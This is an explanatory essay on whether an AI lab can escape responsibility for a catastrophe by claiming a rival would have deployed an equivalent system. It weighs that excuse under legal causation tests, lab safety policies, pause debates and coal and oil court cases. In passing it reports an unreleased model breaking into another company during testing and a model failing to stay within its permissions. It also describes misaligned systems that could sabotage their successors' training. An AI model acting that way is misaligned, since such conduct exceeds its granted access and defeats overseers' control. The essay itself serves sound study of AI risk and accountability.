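# "Someone else would have deployed it": an AI lab's excuse under the but-for, NESS and Halpern–Pearl tests of causation

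## What the excuse claims and the cases used to test it

"Someone else would have deployed it" is a defence against responsibility for harm done by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An AI lab, meaning a company that trains such systems, releases one that turns out to be dangerous, and a catastrophe follows. The lab answers that a competitor would have released an equivalent system anyway, so holding back would have saved nobody. Whether the defence works depends on facts about the competitor and on what it takes for one event to cause another, which lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists explain with rival theories.

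No lab has yet had to offer this defence after a catastrophe. The available sources are a scientist's remark about his own career, some clauses in corporate safety policies and two essays by a chief executive, but most of these are arguments for something else.

The dangerous system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a system follows the instructions of a person who means harm. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary risk framework of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, has a threshold for this danger that covers AI systems that people rely on heavily. These systems also have wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

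Deployment means putting a system to use, whether publicly or only among the lab's own staff. Anthropic expects the sabotage risk to arise soonest inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors. Harm can occur even before deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. But the excuse is about who releases a product, so the cases below all involve public release.

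### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the excuse runs like this:

1. Had this lab held back, a rival would have deployed an equivalent system.
2. So the same harm would have happened anyway.
3. So the lab's release did not cause the harm.
4. So the lab is not responsible for the harm.

Steps 1 and 2 are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had gone differently. To assess one, we take the world as it stood just before the lab's decision, change that decision and as little else as possible, and work out what follows. Nobody can observe the result. Together, the two steps make up the replacement claim: if this lab had held back, a rival would have deployed a system that caused the same harm. Establishing this claim requires evidence about the rival, which no theory of causation can supply. That evidence must show more than that the rival would have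 released a system. A competitor might have released, on schedule, a product with all the same abilities, which customers would consider equivalent, but without the defect that caused the harm.

The "so" in step 3 relies on a theory of causation. Under the but-for test, which courts ordinarily start from, an act is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. On this test, "it would have happened anyway" implies "the lab did not cause it". Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, an act is a cause if the harm depends on it when certain other variables are held at chosen values, within stated limits. A release that fails the but-for test may still count as a cause under either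 of the other two, so all three tests bear on step 3.

Step 4 also has a hidden premise, that nobody is responsible for a harm they did not cause. Moral argument, the law of liability and a measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, the degree of responsibility, all bear directly on this premise. The measure replaces a yes or no with the fraction 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest changes needed before the harm depends on the act. If the harm would depend on a lab's release only after one other fact was changed, k is 1 and the lab's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

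### An excuse is not a justification

People often run this argument together with another one: better us than a less careful rival. Someone who justifies an act accepts that it was theirs and maintains that it was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Someone who makes the excuse can agree that the release was a disaster, and denies having to answer for it. (A lawyer would call the four-step argument a denial of causation and keep the word "excuse" for pleas such as duress. The word here has its everyday sense.)

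The excuse and the justification also depend on different facts. Suppose lab A's system had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the system that rival B would have released in its place had a 20% chance. By releasing first and keeping B's system off the market, A cut the risk by fifteen percentage points. That is a respectable justification, however much moral weight one gives it. Now suppose A's system causes the catastrophe. To use the excuse, A has to show that B's system would have caused it too, and if the two systems fail independently, the chance of that is only 20%. A could strengthen its excuse by showing that both systems shared the flaw that caused the catastrophe, but that would be hard to reconcile with having presented its own system as the careful one.

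The reverse can also happen. If the two systems were equally dangerous and would have failed in the same way, the excuse's factual premise holds, but there is no basis for "better us than them".

### What Hinton and the labs have said

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of present-day AI, gave the best-known statement of the excuse. In a New York Times interview published on 1 May 2023, he said that a part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Fortune (2023) reported the remark the same day, and the Putney Post (2023), a school magazine, reprinted the article.

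Hinton asserts only the first step and leaves the listener to supply the rest. He does not claim that his work caused nothing. He calls the thought a normal excuse and a consolation, which comes close to admitting that it should not persuade anyone else. He was also talking about decades of research. Anyone replacing him would have had to make the same discoveries, while a rival lab with a finished system has much less left to do.

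Anthropic's position is more elaborate, and it changed in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, replaced that approach. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, it argues, and if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

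The competitor clauses sit in an appendix. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, they cover three situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress), and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
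- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- A competitor has adopted a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the standard, without necessarily delaying anything.

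The appendix contains no commitment for a race in which a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a lab would use the excuse. Anthropic does write, though, that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

All this is justification rather than excuse. If a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, that developer's choice makes a difference, and the excuse requires that it make none. Anthropic comes closer to the excuse with what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." In the extreme case, where rivals are certain to cause the whole harm by themselves, the lab's marginal contribution is zero, which is step 2 of the excuse stated in advance.

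Anthropic does not go on to steps 3 and 4, and some of its rules count against them. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal analysis to go ahead, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. Where the analysis plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. A lab that had followed these rules would have a record showing that it knew the absolute risk when it released the model, which would make it harder to claim later that it did not cause the harm.

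OpenAI's clause is in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. In announcing the update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." The company attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

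The clause applies only after a rival's release, so OpenAI would not have to guess what the rival was going to do. The condition about overall risk is again a claim that the act makes little or no difference. OpenAI uses that claim to permit itself to relax its requirements in the future, which makes the clause a justification, though a lawyer could later reuse the claim as part of the excuse.

The clause may not last. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still measuring its Astra model against the framework's thresholds (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but according to Constantin, the company said the same day that it was rewriting the framework.

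Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set out this justification at the greatest length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that builds carefully can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Lotz (2026) covered the sequel the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

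He argues that good practice at one lab puts pressure on the others, through hiring and customers, to copy it. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so his version is not quite "better us than them" where companies are concerned. He does make that argument about states, writing that authoritarian ones must not build AI first.

One of Amodei's premises counts against the excuse. He holds that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed. If he is right, different labs' systems can carry very different risks, and the word "equivalent" in step 1 is hard to defend. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, whereas anyone who fully accepted the excuse would see no point in stopping.

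Critics of the essay dispute the justification. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiation with China. He would accept the danger of losing to China as a reason to resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that a lab which races in order to lead on safety also induces others to race to superintelligence. If so, some of the rivals ready to replace the lab are racing because of it.

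Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher, described how many people he knows in safety teams see the choice, in a post reported in Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Either their firms stop and less conscientious ones take their place, or their firms carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. This choice involves a less careful rival, as in step 1. But a firm that carries on still takes part in any resulting harm, which someone making the excuse has to deny.

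Labs do sometimes hold back, so "had this lab held back" describes something a lab can do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other labs apply comparable standards.

### Four race cases

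The four cases below assume that the replacement claim is true and differ only in how the labs' releases combine. In each case, the labs' systems are misaligned in the same way, the labs are equally well informed, and no lab's system depends on another lab's work or example. A release "suffices" if it would bring about the catastrophe without any other lab's release, given the world's existing users, networks and defences. A catastrophe that strikes the same people some weeks later counts as the same harm, an assumption that favours lab A.

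| Case | What happens | Had lab A held back |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | A and B release on the same day. Either system suffices, and the two take effect together. | B's release would have brought on the catastrophe the same day. |
| Standby rival | A releases and its system does the harm. B has an equivalent system ready and, because A went first, never releases it. | B would have released, and its system would have done the harm. |
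| Late rival | A's system does the harm. B releases on its own schedule a few days later, before anyone has traced the cause, when the damage is already done. | B would have released on the same schedule, and its system would have done the harm. |
| Surplus | A, B and C all release. Any two of the systems suffice together; none suffices alone. | B's and C's releases would have brought on the catastrophe. |

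The Simultaneous case is one of overdetermination, in which two or more acts are each enough to cause the harm and take effect together. For example, two pipes burst in the same minute, and either alone would have filled the cellar. In Simultaneous, lab B can make the same excuse as lab A.

Standby rival and Late rival are cases of preemption, in which one act produces the harm and stops another from producing it. For example, a caretaker switches off the heating at nine and the pipes freeze, but a colleague had orders to switch it off at ten if it was still on. Standby rival follows this pattern, which philosophers call early preemption because the backup never starts. In Late rival, the backup starts and runs its whole course but arrives after the harm, which is called late preemption. Timing matters when modelling these cases, because a list of who released and whether the catastrophe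 happened would be identical for Simultaneous and Late rival. Only the timing shows that B's system did none of the damage in Late rival.

In Surplus, each of the three systems seizes a different third of the computers that control a power grid, and the grid collapses once two thirds are lost. Any two releases are therefore enough to bring it down. Strictly, this is not overdetermination, since no single release is enough, but A can still point out that B and C were enough without it.

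The cases also differ in how much an investigator would have to take on trust. In Simultaneous and Surplus, the other labs' releases are on record. In Late rival, B's release is also on record, but only after the event. In Standby rival, the closest match to what a lab would normally mean by the excuse, B has released nothing, so the whole claim depends on what B would have decided to do.

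## Checking whether a rival would really have deployed

In the Standby rival case, anyone judging lab A's excuse has to infer what lab B would have decided from B's plans, abilities and habits. The job becomes more manageable once the replacement claim is split into four questions:

1. Would any rival have deployed at all? If every rival would have kept its system back, the catastrophe depended on A's release, and even the but-for test counts the release as a cause.
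2. How soon? If the rival was months behind, A's release cost people those months. Researchers and governments also lost time in which they might have found the flaw or prepared for it.
3. Would the rival's system have failed in the same harmful way? If not, then without A's release the world would have had a similar product and no catastrophe, or perhaps a smaller one.
4. Would the rival have acted independently of what A did? If B learned from A how to build its system, or was hurrying only because A was, B might have fallen behind or stopped once A stopped.

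Whether B counts as independent of A depends on which of A's decisions is in dispute. If A cancels its release on the morning of the launch, B already has a finished system and keeps whatever it learned from A. If A had left the race two years earlier, B couldn't have used A's published research or imitated its products, and B's investors might have been in less of a hurry. A lab can therefore have a good excuse for launching but a poor one for its decision to race.

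The excuse needs a yes to all four questions, so modest doubts add up. Say there is a 95% chance that a rival would have deployed, an 80% chance that it would have done so soon enough, a 50% chance that its system had the same flaw and a 90% chance that it was acting independently, each figure assuming a yes to the questions before it. Multiplied together, they give the replacement claim a probability of about 34%. (Uncertainty of this kind is also an input to the lab's degree of blame.)

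Having several rivals strengthens lab A's excuse. If each of five rivals had an independent 20% chance of releasing a system with the fatal flaw, the chance that at least one would have done so is 67%. Labs that train their models in similar ways won't fail independently, but after a catastrophe this also tends to help A, because the failure of A's system is evidence that something is wrong with the shared method. That makes it more likely that rival B's system had the same flaw.

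### What a four-month gap costs

Suppose B was four months behind A, and its system would have killed the same 8 billion people that A's system killed. By releasing first, A took four months of life from each of them, or about 2.7 billion years in total. Killing 67 million people who each had forty years left to live would take away about as many years.

The figure assumes that B's system was certain to kill everyone exactly four months later. It gives every month of life the same weight, regardless of who lives it or how they would have spent it. It also leaves out births and deaths from other causes during those four months, but including them would change the total by well under 1%.

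A more doubtful assumption is that nobody would have used the four months to prevent the catastrophe. Someone might have found the flaw in B's system, or B might have become too afraid to deploy it. If the victims had an average of forty years left, they lost 320 billion person-years in total. A 1% chance of averting the catastrophe would therefore have been worth 3.2 billion person-years in expectation, which is more than the four months themselves. To show that its release shortened the victims' lives by only four months, A would have to rule out such possibilities almost completely.

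The loss shrinks with the gap. If B was only three days behind, as it might be in the Late rival case, the same arithmetic gives about 66 million person-years. The result of the but-for test depends heavily on how precisely we describe the harm, because that determines whether a later catastrophe counts as the same harm.

### How far behind the rivals are

There is a fair amount of evidence on timing, most of it about what rivals' models can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) estimates the lag for models that anyone can download and run. Its *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) reports gaps of four to fourteen months.

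Amodei gave similar figures at the end of November 2026. He wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller developers are not far behind either. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, put its model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander had estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that China was about two years behind the United States. An excuse about a release should therefore rest on estimates of the gap from around the time of that release.

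The lead among AI models can change within weeks. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on its index. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both.

A lab that claims a rival was only a few months away will often be right about capability. But an average over many models is weak evidence about a particular rival on a particular date. Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence that the rival's model would have had the same flaw, because two models can get the same score after different training, and we can't tell from the score whether both would pursue unintended goals in the same circumstances.

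Another problem with these lags is that they come from a world in which the leading labs released their models and rivals learned from the releases. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek credited OpenAI's o1 series with being the first to get better results by lengthening the model's reasoning. The lag of about four months therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek would have had R1 by January 2025 if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself.

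Some rivals may depend on the leader more directly, through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Critics of open-weight labs in China and elsewhere call them "distillation attackers", a label Vitalik Buterin (2026) finds hard to take seriously in *Contra Scott on SURA*. A lab that uses this label for its rivals will have trouble with the excuse, because a rival that copies its models can't release an equivalent until there is something to copy.

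### What the pauses of 2026 can show

Labs held back releases several times in 2026, which might seem to offer a natural experiment. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Two days later, Google announced a new top model, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google restricted access to Argon at first.

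Google had almost certainly settled on Argon before it could have heard about OpenAI's decision, because a model of that size takes months to develop. That makes Google more like lab B in the Late rival case than in the Standby rival case. Argon is good evidence that a rival would have deployed something soon, but not that Google stepped in to fill a gap.

The announcement also leaves open whether Argon shares the fault that made OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone would have to run the same tests on Argon to find out. Even if Argon failed them, it might do less damage than a model on general sale, because only selected customers can use it.

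Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, the long initial pretraining in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and said no incident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

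A model takes months to go from the start of pretraining to public release, so the models rivals released in early December can't show how they reacted to the delay. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI did publish a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. But proposing limits is different from delaying a model, and they may well have drafted the proposal before reading his essay.

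Better evidence would be a rival that changed its launch date after hearing of another lab's pause and gave the pause as its reason in internal documents. This would support the excuse if the rival launched earlier to win the paused lab's customers, but weaken it if the rival delayed to do more testing, because A's restraint would then have spread.

### Does one lab's pause lead others to pause?

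Leaders of several large labs say they would slow down if others did too. In January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answered, "I think so," but added that the coordination would be hard (clip replayed in Shapira's *Special Report*). In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (letter reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

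In what game theorists call an assurance game, labs A and B would each rather pause together than race, but would each rather race than pause alone. Each lab will therefore race if it expects the other to race, and pause if it expects the other to pause. If both race, each can truthfully say that the other would have deployed anyway, even though each is racing only because it expects the other to.

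Not every rival fits this description. Smaller companies told NPR that they feared a freeze would lock in the leading firms' advantage. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, objected to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" on those grounds. Firms like these might well carry on while the leaders paused. But if they are six months or more behind, how soon they would have deployed matters again.

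This became the subject of a public argument in the autumn of 2026. *Against SURA* (Scott Alexander, 31 October 2026) sorts plans for dealing with advanced AI into two broad groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, which applies if there is no global pause, the leading companies that take the danger of misalignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They use systems on the brink of superintelligence to do alignment research, then release at the last possible moment before less careful companies overtake them. Alexander calls this burning the lead.

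Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, its supporters hold that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, that its employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or safety, and that a country that takes alignment seriously should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing. Alexander objects that they have no plan for what to do if the race continues. He complains that some people would give up the chance to carry out Plan C for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the odds of a global pause, or for none. His objection depends on the factual judgement that one lab's withdrawal would hardly influence the others.

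Alexander accepts that premise of the excuse, but he can't accept the rest, because Plan C makes sense only if it matters which lab gets there first. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes an exchange between Alexander and Oliver Habryka in which Alexander gives a really good version of the plan a better than 90% chance of working and puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. Those estimates, like Amodei's view that the risks depend on the builders' choices, are hard to reconcile with calling the labs' systems equivalent.

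Under Plan C, a lab that uses up its whole lead releases its system just before its rival would have. If the system then fails, the release has brought the catastrophe forward by days, whereas releasing as soon as possible might have brought it forward by four months. Oddly, the lab that waited would have a much better excuse on timing alone.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied on 3 November that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its large training runs and possibly its smaller-scale capability research. The lab defines the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The lab resumes training if others do not pause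 in response.

That last condition means nobody has to settle beforehand whether rivals would follow. Alexander expects them not to, while a supporter of stopping might expect them to. A lab could find out by announcing a conditional pause of, say, two months, naming the rivals whose response matters and the evidence it would accept that they had stopped. If they stop too, at least some of their decisions to deploy depended on what this lab did, which casts doubt on the replacement claim. If they carry on, the lab has better support for the claim than it had before, but has lost two months of its lead. A lab that began four months ahead of its nearest rival could accept that loss, since it would still be two months ahead.

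A temporary pause may not show what a rival would do if the lab withdrew for good, because a rival that expects the pause to end in two months may simply wait. It could also stop its largest training runs while continuing the research that would let it catch up quickly afterwards. Even if the test shows whether rivals would hold back, it doesn't show whether their systems share the flaw.

Irving himself thinks Alexander is wrong to treat a conditional pause as simply easier to get than an unconditional one, because a company that pauses conditionally has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' reasoning, which companies tend not to do. It might be tempted, for instance, to read a rival's silence as a refusal, because that would let it resume. Outside monitors could reduce the ambiguity. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that any agreement with China would need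 "ironclad verifiability" unless it was so limited that cheating could not pose an existential military threat.

Anthropic's delay does not fit Irving's design, because Amodei tied its end to the company's security and alignment work and did not mention what rivals do. He does expect to put pressure on rivals, partly through hiring. According to Mowshowitz, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. If that is right, a lab's conduct can change what its rivals do, and a lab that says so will find it harder to argue later that its rivals would have behaved the same whatever it did.

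Employees could run a smaller version of the test. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander imagines OpenAI's managers ordering staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. Organisers at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried to build such a model. If they said yes, that would weaken the managers' prediction and might also stop Anthropic from building the model. Alexander adds that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. The labs have reason to worry about such scrutiny, since in September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development.

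Buterin objects to Plan C for a different reason. He thinks it amounts in practice to the cruder argument that the good side should race ahead of the bad, and he asks what happens when two sides are each convinced that they are right. If several labs each see themselves as the careful one, the rival that a lab calls less careful may say the same about that lab. Mowshowitz rejects any argument that a wrong is fine because somebody else would do it. His objection is moral, so it would stand even if the rival would have deployed.

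### How courts have tested the claim

Fossil fuel producers have made much the same factual claim in court. They have argued that if they stopped supplying coal or oil, others would supply it and emissions would be no lower. Lawyers call this market substitution.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a mining company asked the New South Wales Land and Environment Court to approve an open-cut coal mine near the town of Gloucester after the planning authorities had refused consent. The mine would have produced coking coal, which is used to make steel. The company argued that if it could not open the mine, steelmakers would buy the coal elsewhere.

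Brian Preston, the chief judge, rejected the argument. He found that the company had not shown that other mines would supply the same coal if this one did not. He also reasoned that even if a hypothetical mine might cause the same damage, that was no reason to approve a proposed mine that would. He had other grounds for refusing consent, including the mine's effect on the landscape and on people living nearby.

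The court was making the planning decision afresh, so neither side had a burden of proof like that in an ordinary civil trial. In practice, the gap in the evidence counted against the company, which needed the consent and was relying on the claim.

In *Milieudefensie v Shell*, the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie and other claimants asked a court to order Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells. In May 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered a net cut of 45% by the end of 2030, relative to 2019. Shell had argued that an order would achieve nothing because competitors would take over its business. The judges doubted that competitors would replace all of it, and held that Shell would still bear its own share of responsibility even if they did.

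The Court of Appeal in The Hague set that order aside in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no sufficient basis for setting a specific percentage for a single company. It also gave more weight to substitution. Shell sells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, and could have met a target for its customers' emissions by giving up some of that trade. Another trader would then have sold the same fuel to the same customers. Milieudefensie had evidence that limiting fossil fuel production reduces emissions, but the judges were not satisfied that limiting resale would. The claimants had to show that the order they wanted would be effective, so the lack of evidence counted against them.

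The distinction between producing and reselling applies fairly well to AI. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model is in the reseller's position, since users can get the identical model from another host the same day. A lab that trained the model is more like the producer, since without that lab someone else would have to build a replacement.

The fuel cases were easier in another respect. A tonne of coking coal from one mine does roughly the same damage to the climate as a tonne from another, so the courts could concentrate on whether substitutes would appear. With AI systems, whether the substitute would have done the same damage is also in dispute. All these courts were also considering future emissions from a mine that had not yet been dug, whereas a lab making the excuse would be responding to a catastrophe that had already happened and making a hypothetical claim about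 what its rival would have done.

Much of the evidence about that rival would be in its own files, including its training records, internal test results and planned launch date. Lab A could not obtain them without Lab B's cooperation or a court order, and Lab B would have little reason to help prove that it had been about to release an equally dangerous system.

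## Applying the but-for test

Suppose lab A does obtain lab B's files, and they show that B was about to release an equally dangerous system. A would then argue that its own release didn't cause the catastrophe, and a court would normally start with the but-for test. The tort scholar David Robertson, in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, sets out the test for a negligence case in four steps:

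1. Identify the injury that the lawsuit is about.
2. Identify the conduct that was allegedly negligent.
3. Imagine that conduct corrected as far as necessary to make it non-negligent, changing nothing else.
4. Ask whether the victim would then probably have escaped the injury.

Under the but-for test, A's release counts as a cause only if the victims would more likely than not have been safe without it. In a civil case, the victims normally have to prove this. A therefore doesn't have to prove that someone else would have deployed the system. It only has to stop the victims from meeting their burden of proof.

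In the earlier illustration, the replacement claim had a probability of about 34%, leaving a 66% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without A's release. In a civil trial, the release would therefore count as a cause. The same evidence could fall short in a criminal trial, where the prosecution would have to prove the point beyond reasonable doubt, since a one-in-three chance that the victims would have died anyway is surely enough for a reasonable doubt.

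### Correcting the lab's conduct

In the but-for test, the defendant's corrected conduct may still include the same activity, done carefully. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court imagines him driving at a safe speed, not staying at home. For a lab, the correction depends on what a careful lab would have done. If the flaw was easy to find and repair, a careful lab might have released a repaired system on the same day.

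That could change the result in the Standby rival case. Suppose B kept its system back because A had already won the customers. A safe release by A would also have kept B out, and there would have been no catastrophe, so A's release of the flawed system was a but-for cause. The excuse still works if B stayed out only because of the catastrophe, or if a careful lab would have needed months to repair the system, since in either case B would have released its own system. A would have to argue that it had no safe system to release, which would be embarrassing for a lab that had just launched the product.

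In the Simultaneous, Late rival and Surplus cases, the other labs release regardless of what A does, so a safe release by A would have saved nobody. From here on, we assume that the careful choice was to hold back.

### Changing nothing else

The instruction to change nothing else is ambiguous when a rival reacts to the lab. In Standby rival, B released nothing. If we remove A's release and keep B's inaction fixed, no dangerous system reaches the public, so A's release is a but-for cause. If we remove A's release and let B respond, B launches, so A's release is not a but-for cause.

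Courts generally consider how people would have responded if the defendant had acted differently. Robertson gives the example of a man who hurts himself by misusing a product and sues the manufacturer for failing to warn him. If he admits that he wouldn't have read a warning, he will probably lose. The judge changes only the manufacturer's conduct, by supposing that it gave a warning, and then considers how the man would have behaved. A's lawyers can likewise ask the court to consider what B would have done if A hadn't deployed the system.

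Nobody could hold everything else fixed, because the injury has to be free to change. But there is some reason to hold B's conduct fixed, since B's release never happened. The Halpern–Pearl definition permits this under stated conditions, whereas the but-for test has no rule for choosing which facts to hold fixed.

### Results in the four cases

If rivals are free to react, the catastrophe would have come without A's release in all four cases, which gives these results.

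| Case | Is A's release a but-for cause? | Is any other lab's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | No | No. Without B, A's system would have caused the catastrophe. |
| Standby rival | No | No. B released nothing. |
| Late rival | No | No. A's system had already done the damage. |
| Surplus | No | No. Any two labs were enough without the third. |

Under the but-for test, B does not count as a cause of the harm in Standby rival or Late rival. That is reasonable, because B's system did no damage. But A does not count as a cause either, even though its system did all the damage.

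In Simultaneous and Surplus, every lab's system took part in the catastrophe, but each lab can say that the other systems would have caused it anyway. By the but-for test, therefore, no single release was a cause, although nobody would have died if all the labs had held back their systems.

An Alabama court accepted a result like this in 1928. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit the plaintiff without pressing the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would alone have prevented the collision. The plaintiff sued only the rental company, which the court cleared, but as Robertson notes, the same reasoning would have cleared the driver too.

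### Why courts keep the test

The but-for test is still a good practical way to find out what obeying the rules would have achieved. In all four cases, a law that bound only lab A would have prevented nothing. A regulator needs to know this before writing the law, so that it can bind labs B and C as well.

The test is also simpler than its competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of a drug that the defendant illegally supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on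 that count, holding that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, compared two baseball games. If a team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be odd to say that. But by the same reasoning, the 5–2 victory didn't result from any of the five runs, since the team would still have won 4–2 without any one of them. The Surplus case has the same structure, because there were three releases and two were enough.

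Scalia's argument about vagueness is better. A person facing 20 years in prison is entitled to a clearer rule than the government's looser test. The government said this test would exclude causes that were too insubstantial, but it couldn't say how substantial a cause had to be. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%.

The justices in *Burrage* required a but-for cause "at least" where the drug was not enough to kill by itself. They left open what to do when one attacker stabs a man at the same moment as another shoots him, and each wound is fatal. A therefore couldn't rely on *Burrage* in Simultaneous, where its system was enough by itself. In Surplus, where it was not, A could cite the decision if charged under a statute with similar wording.

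Scalia described but-for causation as a traditional background principle for reading statutes. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, argues that the Supreme Court created this presumption in 2013, that it was not certain until 2020, and that a quick look at the Court's decisions from the past forty years disproves the claim that it is ancient. The presumption's age doesn't affect whether courts apply it today, but it matters if a lab's lawyers argue that no other reading was ever available.

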